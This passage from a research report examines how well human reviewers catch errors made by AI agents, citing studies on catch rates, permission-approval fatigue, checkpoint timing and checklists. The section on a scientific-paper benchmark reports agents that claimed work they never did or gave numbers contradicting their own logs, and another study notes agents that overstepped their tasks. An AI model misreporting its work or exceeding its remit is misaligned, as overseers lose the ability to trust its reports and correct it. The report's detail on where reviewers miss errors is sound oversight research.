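Cheaper staff therefore have to compete with automated flagging as well as with experts. The checklist scheme costs $57,500 a month. The flagging system described earlier, with a catch rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 10%, costs about $25,400, including an expert's checks on a sample of unflagged runs but not the software itself. It would also find more faults, about 204 compared with 180, if experts recognised 80% of the faulty runs it flagged. The checklist is cheaper only if the software's false alarm rate exceeds about 30%. VeriCUA's results implied rates of 12% to 40%, depending on the test environment, so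 either method could be cheaper. Reviewers still have an advantage when the software can't access the evidence, for example when someone has to ask the warehouse whether 60 or 100 boxes arrived.

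## Whether human checkers find agents' errors

The costs above for the invoice agent assume that an expert notices 80% of faulty runs and a checklist reviewer 60%. Both numbers are invented, but every way of staffing the work depends on such rates, because even when software flags a run, a person still has to see what is wrong with it. Few researchers have measured what share of an agent's errors people find, and their results so far are mostly well below 80%.

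### Three studies of people checking a web agent

The most detailed evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could watch the agent, correct it or start again. The researchers had chosen tasks on which the agent sometimes made mistakes. Participants working with the agent got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none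 of them reached the right answer. These figures count wrong final results, not missed errors, because some participants may notice an error but fail to fix it.

The second study comes closer to measuring a catch rate. Participants judged finished runs using one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with citations to screenshots, or a list of the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. They could also consult the original trace. Two-thirds of the agent's answers were wrong.

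| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The list looks best, but each figure for wrong answers comes from only 23 judgements (39% is nine of them and 65% is 15). The gap of 26 percentage points has a margin of error of about 28 points. The tasks also differed between summaries, and the flowchart may have had the hardest ones. People spent about a third longer with the list, which could explain some of its advantage.

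For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list and linked each item to the relevant place in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with the new interface and four with Magentic-UI's ordinary display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a web browser freely.

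Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary interface and 230 with the new one. Individual times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation. After the correction, g is -0.65, which is negative because the new interface was faster.

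| Outcome | Ordinary display | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | -0.65 | -1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct verdicts on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | -0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly only because false alarms fell from two to none. With the new interface, people who missed an error were a little more confident than people who found one (4.8 against 4.2).

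The sample is too small to show much about the interface. The intervals for time and accuracy both include zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. If the 24 judgements were independent, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%, compared with the 54% observed, but they all concerned the same four wrong answers. Participants could have answered the questions unaided, as an expert could process an invoice, but they lacked the practice of seeing hundreds of similar cases.

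Still, the result suggests that competent people miss more than a few errors even with the evidence on the screen. If the invoice company's experts caught 54% of faults instead of 80%, full review would find about 162 of the month's 300 faulty runs instead of 240. Each fault found would cost about $1,030 instead of $690, and random samples would have to be larger to allow for the extra misses.

### Why a reasonable-looking run misleads

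Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But an agent can follow a good plan and get one step wrong, for instance by opening the right page and reading the wrong number. The flowchart showed the plan most clearly but made such errors hardest to see. An invoice run in which the agent misread 60 boxes as 100 would look the same on a flowchart as a correct one.

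People also tended to check whatever was easy to check. In the third study, they often verified the arithmetic, or compared a screenshot with the text, and missed an error somewhere else. Others found the mere presence of evidence reassuring. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the new interface contributed to this misplaced confidence by putting a green tick beside each requirement described as met in the agent's trace, even when the trace was wrong. A company that filled in its reviewers' checklists with the agent's own answers would run the same risk.

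Omissions are even harder to find. Participants could confirm a fact the agent had found, but couldn't tell whether it had searched thoroughly enough. If the invoice agent never looks for an earlier payment, the trace contains no suspicious step for a reviewer to notice.

### When in a run a check works best

A check in the middle of a run can stop an early error from spoiling the steps after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the timing of such checks as a problem of saving time. They first watched eight people supervise agents. The common pattern was to confirm the result, look back for the first mistake, tell the agent how to correct it, and wait while it redid the work.

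Suppose each step succeeds with probability p and the next check comes after k steps. All k steps are correct with probability p^k, and the first error falls on step m with probability p^(m − 1) × (1 − p). The expected time for that stretch of work, leaving out the agent's first attempt, is then:

confirmation time + the sum, for m from 1 to k, of p^(m − 1) × (1 − p) × [m × inspection time per step + correction time + (k − m + 1) × redo time per step]

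The full model adds the expected time for the rest of the task, and a program works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks that takes the least expected time overall. More frequent checks add confirmation time to every run but reduce the time spent inspecting and redoing work on runs that fail.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model's schedule on 48 people from a university, who supervised a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Participants saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when it came late.

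This study measured time, not how many errors people found, and its model assumes that a person who checks always judges correctly. In the preliminary study, participants failed to identify the error in five of 40 trials. The simulated agent also performed poorly, with a success rate per step between 87.5% and 93%, so it would get only about a third of whole runs right.

The calculation changes for an agent that is right 97% of the time. If a check halfway through adds one minute to every invoice run, it must save more than 33 minutes on each faulty run to save time overall, even if every fault occurs before the check. The better reason to pause the invoice agent midway is that its next step sends money.

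*Where Must the Human Remain in the Loop?*, an abstract by Dhaundiyal, Prasad and colleagues for the ISPOR Europe 2026 conference, reports larger benefits from human review. It examined AI-assisted health technology assessment, which judges the evidence for a treatment's value. Experts reviewed 100 intermediate outputs from ten cancer scenarios and found 40 errors. All 40 remained without a checkpoint, 24 with a final review, 14 with a review at the midpoint, and none when experts reviewed each important stage.

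However, nobody observed reviewers finding or missing those errors at the checkpoints. The team decided in advance which checkpoint could reasonably catch each type of error, then counted what would be left. The zero therefore depends on the assumption that experts catch every error they could catch. If they caught 54%, as in the third Magentic-UI study, about 18 of the 40 errors would remain, unless a later checkpoint gave the experts a second chance. The abstract is more useful for showing where errors become visible. Under the same assumptions, the final review would leave one of the 14 most serious errors and the midpoint review would leave none, so a team with time for only one check would do better to check at the midpoint. All six authors work at Evalueserve, and they call for tests with real timings.

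### How often people approve an agent's requests

Approving a single action should be easier than judging a whole run, but people often do it with little thought. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

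To find out whether people were reading permission requests, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published the study to support its decision to make the classifier the default, and the conditions put the human reviewers at a disadvantage. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point, so testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with. It doesn't give false alarm rates for this experiment either. But even if people caught three times as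 many dangerous commands when working on their own code, they would still approve most of them.

Claude Code users check some other decisions more closely. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and describe work the user cares about. However, a user may reject a plan without finding an error, because they prefer another approach.

People tend to automate more approvals as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to an Anthropic usage study reported by The Decoder. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) note in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that experienced users use automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have sensibly replaced constant approvals with watching the agent and stepping in.

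Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%), so the results don't support the idea that warning people about the risks is enough. The developers reported their own habits, and they were volunteers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site.

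In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They caution against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may just be tired. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When the agent overstepped its task, a person had usually approved the action explicitly.

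Some approval requests don't give people enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 of these, and the approval request was uninformative in 31, with some overlap. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but reveals nothing about the script's code. Similarly, a request to pay a supplier $4,800 doesn't show whether the goods arrived.

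### Attention over months, and when faults are rare

People may also become less thorough over months of similar work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten software changes proposed by coding agents. They approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Their average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell between January and June 2025, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

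Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, mainly because reviewers who approved more also commented less. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, since reviewers who find fewer problems have less to comment on. The agents also received updates during the period, and the study did not separately measure the quality of their code, so some of the extra approvals may have been correct.

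The rarity of errors could be a bigger problem than habit. At least half of the answers were wrong in the second and third Magentic-UI studies, and six of the seven trials each participant completed in Zhou and colleagues' study contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay alert. An expert who reads 48 invoice runs a day, of which 3% are faulty, will see only one or two faults a day.

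Only Anthropic's test resembles this, with one dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones, and its catch rate was by far the lowest. But a permission request takes seconds to answer, while an invoice run takes minutes, so rarity may not be the reason. None of these studies varied how common errors were while keeping everything else the same.

If experts pay less attention when errors are rare, they should catch a larger share of the errors in flagged runs than in a complete queue. In the earlier flagging example, about one flagged run in five was faulty, compared with one run in 33 overall. But experts could learn to dismiss flags if false alarms are frequent.

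### Keeping checkers alert

A company can make faults more common by planting some. If it adds 500 faulty test runs to the month's 10,000, the faulty share rises from 3% to 7.6%. Reading the extra runs costs $1,250 in checklist reviewers' time or about $8,300 in experts' time. The planted faults need to vary, because reviewers who see only wrong amounts will learn to check only amounts. The company should also tell reviewers soon afterwards which ones they missed, or the exercise will measure their attention without improving it.

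Anthropic's study shows that planting faults can expose poor checking. It is not yet clear whether planting makes people better at finding real faults, but it can show when reviewers tire. About 95 planted faults from the first hours of a shift and another 95 from the last would usually be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 65% to 45%. If the company found such a fall, it could shorten the sessions or mix the checking with other work.

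Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, so that nobody handles too large a share of the agent's work, and auditing anyone who approves many items in a row without objecting. They have not tested either idea. Rotation might help with habits that form over months, but it would do nothing about a decline within one session. New reviewers would also know less about the suppliers.

Auditing long series of approvals helps detect careless checking only where a careful reviewer would object fairly often. A checklist reviewer who correctly escalates 10% of runs has about a 0.5% chance of passing any given 50 in a row, so such a series is worth investigating. But a careful user who correctly approves 97% of an agent's requests will approve any given 50 in a row about 22% of the time, so a series of that length is weak evidence of carelessness.

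The sample checklist already gives reviewers independent access to source data, which helps them find errors that the agent's account conceals. In Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study, the most common error was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. In one travel task, the agent's log gave the start date as 4 July while the screen showed 9 July. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' pizza task, one participant believed a log that listed three items in the basket when the browser showed two.

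Giving checkers access to a browser does not guarantee that they will catch a high share of errors. Many participants in the third Magentic-UI study used the browser to redo the task themselves, but the group still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Participants had only about five minutes per answer, and several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

The order in which people see the evidence may also matter. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that they can't sway it toward approval. The classifier did worse on a small set of real cases when it could see both the agent's messages and the tools' outputs. An invoice company could similarly ask reviewers to compare the invoice, delivery record and payment before they read the agent's reasoning. Reviewers would still need the trace afterwards to find missing or repeated tool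 calls.

### An experiment to measure catch rates

Researchers would need to test experts and other people on the same runs, under working conditions, to settle how many faults each group finds. They could take several thousand finished invoice runs, have a separate panel identify the correct ones, and plant errors of all seven kinds described earlier in copies of those. Forty experts and 40 checklist reviewers would then check a share of these runs at normal speed, with access to the source records. The researchers would randomly assign half of each group to a queue with 3% faulty runs and the other half to a queue with 30%, and would place the faulty runs randomly within each queue.

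To distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 60%, each group of 20 people needs about 80 faulty runs. At a fault rate of 3%, each group has to read about 2,700 runs, or 135 per person, which takes an expert about three days and a checklist reviewer about two. At the pay rates used for the invoice agent, the reading would cost about $104,000 for all four groups, which is less than the cost of one month of full expert review. The researchers would need more runs if some people are much better checkers than others, or if some faults are much easier to see. Distinguishing 80% from 70% would take about 290 faulty runs per group, so each group would have to read nearly 10,000 runs at a 3% fault rate.

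The researchers should record false alarms and checking time as well as catches, because a checker can catch every fault by rejecting everything. If experts find many more faults than the others in the 3% queue, the company can work out whether the extra catches justify the experts' pay. If both groups do much better in the 30% queue, more of the budget should go to flagging and planted errors than to extra reading time. If experts miss nearly half the faults in both queues, paying them to read every run gives the company much less protection than it might expect for the price.

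## Whether a checklist can carry expert judgement

The checklist scheme for the invoice agent works only if a reviewer paid $25 an hour, answering questions that an expert wrote, finds most of the faults the expert would have found. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving experts and less expert people the same checklist and the same agents' runs. TRAIL used two tiers of staff, but its researchers corrected the annotators' labels instead of reading the traces separately, so the two groups' results can't be compared. The evidence below is therefore all indirect. Some comes from annotators and experts who answered checklist questions about agents' work, and some from novices who worked with an agent without a checklist. The rest comes from medicine, where laboratories have long divided screening between technologists and doctors.

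### How small errors add up over a list

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people answer 2,458 yes/no questions, each about whether an agent's work met a single written requirement, such as a project rule for a coding agent. About a third of the questions were about complete coding runs, which averaged 49,400 tokens, and the rest were about research reports.

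The team tried several professional annotation firms, kept the most accurate for each kind of work, trained them further and clarified the guidelines. An internal group then answered every question separately. Its answers matched the firms' on 90.4% of questions, and the team went back to the evidence to settle the rest.

Accuracy here is the average of the share of met requirements that people recognised as met and the share of unmet requirements that they recognised as unmet. People scored 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding runs. These scores are probably slightly too high, because nobody rechecked questions that both groups had answered wrongly in the same way.

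An accuracy of 90% sounds good enough until a reviewer has to answer ten questions about every run. One mistaken "no" sends a correct run to an expert. If a reviewer wrongly answers "no" to a share e of the items that a correct run satisfies, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of a needless escalation is:

1 − (1 − e)^10

Reviewers escalate about 10% of correct runs when e is 1%. When e is 9.5%, they escalate 63%, and the scheme costs more than having experts read everything. The 10% escalation rate assumed for the invoice agent requires e to stay below about 0.9%.

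Invoice reviewers should do much better than 9.5%, since comparing two amounts is easier than searching a long coding run for a broken rule. Their mistakes would also tend to fall on the same difficult runs, which would reduce the number of runs affected. But the calculation is still a good reason to keep the list short and drop any item that reviewers often get wrong.

The wording of items matters too. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the requirements in their source material because people could not settle them reliably. Some depended on personal preference or on information that the annotator didn't have, and others combined several conditions. Nobody can check a requirement to use the "most up-to-date" information, for example, unless someone sets a date. By this standard, item 2 of the sample invoice checklist needs splitting, because it covers the payee, the bank account and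 recent changes.

Annotating the answers also took about 500 hours of skilled work, or roughly six minutes per answer if the two groups took equally long. The invoice scheme allows its reviewer 36 seconds per item. Long outputs presumably account for much of the difference.

Models did almost as well as the people. The best models scored 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding runs. Scores on questions about tool use varied widely, from 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 59% for the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. If an expert can make a question simple enough for a cheaper reviewer, a good model may well be able to answer it.

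### Why agreement does not show that reviewers are right

Clear instructions can make checkers very consistent. *Emergence WebVoyager*, a revised test of web agents, has guidelines for setting up tasks, handling failures and judging results, and its annotators agreed 95.9% of the time. Under these guidelines, OpenAI's Operator agent succeeded on 68.6% of tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. Some of that gap may come from differences in the tasks or websites, but even consistent teams can get very different results if they define success differently.

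Two people can also agree because they miss the same errors. If the invoice checklist had no item about duplicate invoices, two careful reviewers would both pass every duplicate.

Even independent mistakes hardly reduce agreement between reviewers when faults are rare. Suppose 3% of runs are faulty, and two reviewers each catch 60% of the faulty runs and wrongly mark 2% of the correct ones as faulty. They will agree on about 95% of runs, mostly because both pass the correct ones. If they miss exactly the same faults, their agreement rises to 96%, but together they catch fewer faults.

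The same problem arises when most work is bad. For *TraceDance* (2026), a set of tests built from records of agents in real use, two people rated 84 responses and passed 16.7%. A panel of automated judges agreed with them 81.0% of the time, less than the 83.3% they would have reached by failing every response. Corrected for chance, agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.40 between the panel and the people, and 0.31 between the two people.

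How often annotators agree also depends on what they are asked. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), six annotators read 18 traces of a model's reasoning. They mostly agreed on whether the final answer was correct, but they agreed less than half the time on exactly where the first error occurred.

| Question | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Did the web agent succeed at its task? | 95.9% | *Emergence WebVoyager* |
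| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% | *The Answer Is Not the Argument* |
| Does the agent's output meet this requirement? | 90.4% | Peng and colleagues |
| Does the reasoning contain an error? | 85.9% | *The Answer Is Not the Argument* |
| Which step contains the first error? | 43.4% | *The Answer Is Not the Argument* |

These studies used different material, so small differences between the rows mean little. Still, they support the earlier advice to ask about results where possible. For *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two annotators read 40 random traces and judged whether the agent had genuinely verified its work. Their agreement was low (kappa 0.29). Item 4 of the invoice checklist avoids this kind of judgement by having the reviewer search for duplicate invoices.

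### An expert who could not tell good runs from bad

A checklist can also fail when an expert uses it. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 16 image-analysis tasks, such as counting cells or tracking bacteria, taken from published biology studies. Those studies supplied the right answers. A separate list of 105 yes/no questions covered the quality of the work, including whether the agent had read the image channels correctly, chosen a suitable method and labelled its figures.

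A cell biologist on the team applied the checklist to 20 runs, with 49 to 75 questions for each. The biologist answered 1,085 of the 1,273 questions and skipped 188, either because the files didn't contain enough information to answer them or because the questions didn't apply. Thirteen of the checklist's 105 questions went unanswered in at least half of the runs where they came up. One of these asked whether the agent had respected the user's choice of tools, even on tasks where the user hadn't chosen any.

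Some of the gaps came from the agents' record-keeping. The biologist skipped 8% of questions for the agent with the fullest records and 20% for the one with the poorest. A company that wants cheap checking therefore has to make its agent save the evidence reviewers need.

The biologist's scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with whether the results were right. Five runs had almost entirely wrong results, yet the biologist scored the quality of their work between 74% and 82%. Giving some questions more weight made little difference. Most of the failures concerned presentation, such as a missing colour bar or draft figure legend, and hardly any run failed the questions the team considered critical.

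With 20 runs, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3, so a weak connection remains possible. The list was also meant to judge the method separately from the final number, and the biologist couldn't confirm a cell count without the original images, which were too large to provide. An invoice reviewer who opens the delivery record is much better able to check the answer. But a company could easily make the same mistake by filling a checklist with signs of professional work, which a capable agent produces whether or not its answer is right.

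BIABench also tested whether an expert's written advice helped the agents. An image-analysis specialist wrote a recommended procedure for each task, but these procedures barely changed the average score. For one model, the advice raised the bacteria-tracking score from 0.32 to 0.94 and lowered the cell-counting score from 0.83 to 0.42. People might follow such advice more sensibly than agents do, but the experts should still test a new checklist on known cases before relying on it.

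### Finding the evidence for each item

A reviewer can't answer a good question without the right documents. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from donated records and set eight tasks with 72 scoring criteria. Before any agents were tested, two reviewers judged whether an employee in the relevant job could see enough evidence to settle each criterion. They agreed on 66 of the 72. Seven criteria needed further discussion, and one of these had a real gap in the evidence.

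Choosing the files was harder. Two specialists, each with more than ten years in the industry, separately chose which files each task needed. They typically chose nine of the hundreds the employee could open, and their selections differed on five of the eight tasks. One specialist left out a necessary file on two tasks.

The agents in these tests mainly struggled to find evidence. They met 77% of the criteria when they worked from a specialist's selection and 68% when they had to search everything the employee could see. When they found the evidence, they did about equally well in both conditions. If people are similar, the "evidence to open" column of the invoice checklist may help reviewers as much as the questions do. A second expert should check that column, because a reviewer who opens only the listed documents won't notice if the list omits one.

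### What a checklist leaves out

Experts can't list every requirement before they have seen the work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes people who wrote criteria for judging a language model's output and then graded some examples. They needed criteria to grade the output, but had to do some grading before they could work out what their criteria were. In what the paper calls criteria drift, several added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, or changed what an existing criterion meant. For example, some had wanted every item in a list to be a proper noun, but after seeing the results they settled for most of the items being proper nouns.

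Because of drift, the first version of a checklist will be incomplete, and two reviewers trained a month apart may understand an item differently. The company can reduce these problems by recording every change to the list with an example and having all reviewers practise on that example.

Standards can also change while the work stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on answers from models that nobody had updated. For 17 of 18 models, the share of votes that rejected both answers in a pair rose significantly, by an average of 1.4 percentage points a month. Tracked separately, nearly all of these models would have seemed to be getting worse. Subtracting the change seen in pairs that did not involve the model left only 0.19 points a month. The invoice company could do something similar by slipping a fixed set of old runs into the queue each month.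 If reviewers start to fail more of those runs, their standards have changed, whether or not the agent has.

A checklist also depends on who writes it. According to *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), ordinary users tend to write more criteria about clarity, format and tone, and put less emphasis on technical correctness. Invoice reviewers who wrote their own list might include thorough questions about the letter to the supplier and none about contract terms. Language models can also write poor lists. For *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators compared pairs of answers using criteria written by people and then criteria written by a model. They struggled with the weaker model-written criteria, which suggests that careful reviewers can't make up for a bad list.

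Experts seem to write better criteria while they are correcting real work. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), 30 people completed 600 writing and design tasks with an agent. As each person edited the agent's work or commented on it, a language model turned the corrections into new criteria, which the person could change. The resulting lists caught 16% to 22% more failures than lists written by models or people alone. Writing and design depend heavily on personal taste, so the gain might be smaller for invoices. But the method would add very little work at the invoice company, because its experts already correct the runs that reviewers escalate, and each correction could become a draft checklist item.

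Some experts want to know whether they can trust the work, as well as whether it meets their requirements. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists proposed follow-up studies to 15 of their papers and stated what each study would have to achieve. A model drafted the task descriptions and scoring lists, and the scientists made 112 edits. Each study had one list covering its scientific goals and another covering integrity, including whether the reported numbers matched the experiment logs.

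None of the agents' 135 papers satisfied every condition, and 114 failed on integrity. Most often, the agent had claimed work it never did or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own 15, so its relatively good result (11 passed on integrity) deserves some caution.

Lee, Kim and colleagues describe the scientists' conditions as necessary, so a paper that fails one isn't good enough. A paper that meets them all could still be poor science for a reason nobody wrote down. Similarly, a "no" on the invoice checklist is a good reason to stop a payment, but ten "yes" answers show only that the run avoided the problems the expert thought of.

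### Questions that need an expert

Difficult items can go to different people. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which evaluated Russian-language models, assigned some criteria to crowd workers and others to panels of experts. The experts also took some criteria that looked general but turned out to need specialist knowledge. Similarly, in the invoice scheme, reviewers record that a delivery is incomplete and an expert decides whether the contract allows full payment.

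This works only when the reviewer can see that something needs an expert. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where that is hard. Twenty professionals, including designers, product managers and data scientists, used the same coding agent and had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. As the instructions said, the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to invent a substitute measure of leaving.

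Without guidance, the agent built the measure it was meant to predict from some of the same information it then used to make the predictions. The model appeared to be more than 90% accurate only because it was recovering the formula the agent had used to build the measure. Of the 15 participants who submitted a working model, 11 had this fault in their notebooks.

Participants with more data-science experience more often broke the task into parts, questioned assumptions and reviewed the agent's work critically. Novices more often let the agent make important decisions and struggled to evaluate the result. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit something invalid. Those who trusted the agent more were more confident, but their work was no better.

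This favours expert checking, though the study is small and presents its findings as hypotheses. The participants were also directing an agent under time pressure, and the novices had no checklist. An expert who knew about the fault could write a simple item for it: "Was any column used to create the leaving measure also used to predict it?" A novice could answer by comparing two lists of columns. Thinking of the question is the difficult part, and expertise may matter much less once the question is written.

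Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a requirements list did not make people meaningfully more accurate, but the agent had written that list itself. An expert's list, checked against source documents, might work better, but nobody has tested this.

### How laboratories screen cervical smears

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have used two tiers of staff for decades. A cytotechnologist, who has specialist training but is not a doctor, examines each slide of cells under a microscope. Most slides are normal. In the United States, federal rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 require a supervising doctor, normally a pathologist, to confirm every slide on which the technologist finds abnormal or even reactive cells. Congress passed the law after newspapers reported that overworked laboratory staff had missed cancers.

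Those rules contain several safeguards that an invoice company could adopt. The laboratory must re-examine at least 10% of the cases that technologists call negative before it reports the results of those cases. It must choose some at random and some from patients at higher risk. A technologist may examine no more than 100 slides a day, over at least eight hours. Within that maximum, the supervisor sets each technologist's limit according to their performance and reviews it at least every six months. When a patient turns out to have cancer or a high-grade abnormality, the laboratory must re-examine her negative slides from the previous five years.

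The workload is close to that of the invoice scheme. A hundred slides in eight hours allows 4.8 minutes per slide, while the invoice reviewer has six minutes per run and checks 80 a day. The 10% re-examination rate is twice the invoice scheme's audit rate. Re-examining 10% of the 9,000 runs that reviewers pass each month would mean 900 audits, which would cost $15,000 if experts did them.

The laboratory rules let an experienced technologist do the re-examination. If a senior invoice reviewer on $40 an hour (another invented figure) spent 10 minutes on each audit, 900 audits would cost $6,000, which is less than experts now cost for half as many. A senior reviewer would be good at catching carelessness but would probably share the other reviewers' blind spots, so experts should still do some of the audits.

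A random 10% sample would contain only about 12 of the 120 faulty runs that invoice reviewers pass. The company could recheck more selectively after a known failure. When it discovers that it has overpaid a supplier, it could recheck the runs it passed for that supplier over the past year, which would take little effort.

The comparison is weaker in two other ways. Cytotechnologists train for a long time to recognise abnormal cells by eye, and they don't work through ten fixed questions. Their success is a reason to trust trained specialists who are not doctors, but it is weaker evidence for trusting people who have only a checklist. Abnormal cells also look much the same from year to year, while an agent may start making a different kind of error as soon as the company changes its model.

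Everything the technologist has to judge is on the slide, whereas the evidence about an invoice is spread over several systems, and the agent may have left out a step. However, a reviewer who doubts an invoice can look for more evidence, while a technologist can't find cells that the smear failed to collect. Uncollected cells are one reason that estimates of how many abnormalities smear tests miss vary so widely and are a poor guide to how many abnormal slides technologists overlook.

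Patients usually get another smear after a few years, which gives the laboratory a second chance to find a slow-growing abnormality, but a wrong payment may never be checked again. Several countries, including England and Australia, have in effect moved towards flagging. They now test first for the virus that causes most cervical cancers, and examine cells only when that test is positive.

### A trial that would settle the question

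The catch-rate experiment proposed earlier would compare experts with checklist reviewers, but it could not show whether a difference came from the people or from the list. A better trial would have four groups of 20 people: experts with the checklist, experts without it, lower-paid reviewers with it, and lower-paid reviewers without it. All four groups would check the same runs, with access to the same source records.

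Someone who didn't write the checklist should supply the faults. Suppose the trial uses 1,600 invoice runs, of which 160 are faulty. Half of the faults would be kinds the checklist covers, such as a wrong amount or a changed bank account, and half would be kinds it doesn't, such as the agent ignoring a discount the supplier had agreed to by email. With 80 faults in each half, the trial could distinguish catch rates about as finely as the earlier experiment did.

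| Group | Time per run | Reading cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts without the checklist | 10 minutes | $26,700 |
| Experts with the checklist | 10 minutes | $26,700 |
| Reviewers with the checklist | 6 minutes | $4,000 |
| Reviewers without the checklist | 6 minutes | $4,000 |

Other experts would then examine the runs that the two groups of reviewers escalated, and a fault would count as caught only if these experts confirmed it. At the rates assumed for the invoice scheme, this would add about $11,000, bringing the total to roughly $72,000. That is less than half the cost of one month of full expert review, but it excludes preparing the faulty runs. The 10% fault rate is higher than in real work and may keep everyone more alert than usual. At a realistic 3%, the reading alone would cost about $204,000.

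The researchers should report the catch rate, false alarm rate and total cost for each group, and keep faults the checklist covers separate from those it doesn't. Suppose reviewers with the checklist catch 80% of the faults it covers but only 10% of the others. If the checklist covers 95% of the company's real faults, the reviewers will catch about 77% of all faults, nearly as many as an expert who catches 80%. If it covers only 70%, they will catch 59%, close to the 60% assumed in the cost calculations. Audits in which experts read runs without the checklist would show which case the company is in.

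If reviewers do equally well with and without the checklist, it adds nothing, and the company might do better to spend the money on training. If experts find fewer unlisted faults when they use the checklist, it is narrowing their attention, and they should read each run freely before answering the checklist's questions. If reviewers using the checklist miss many of the faults it covers, the experts should find out which items failed and test a revised checklist before the company uses it in place of their own reading.

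## Whether checking effort must grow with the number of tasks

A company's checking can grow because its agents do more tasks or because each task gets longer. If the invoice company goes from 10,000 invoices a month to 100,000, full expert review takes ten times as much work. The checklist scheme also takes ten times as much, except for writing the checklist, which is done only once. The flagging system sends experts about 12,250 runs instead of 1,225. Only the random sample stays the same size, at about 299 runs.

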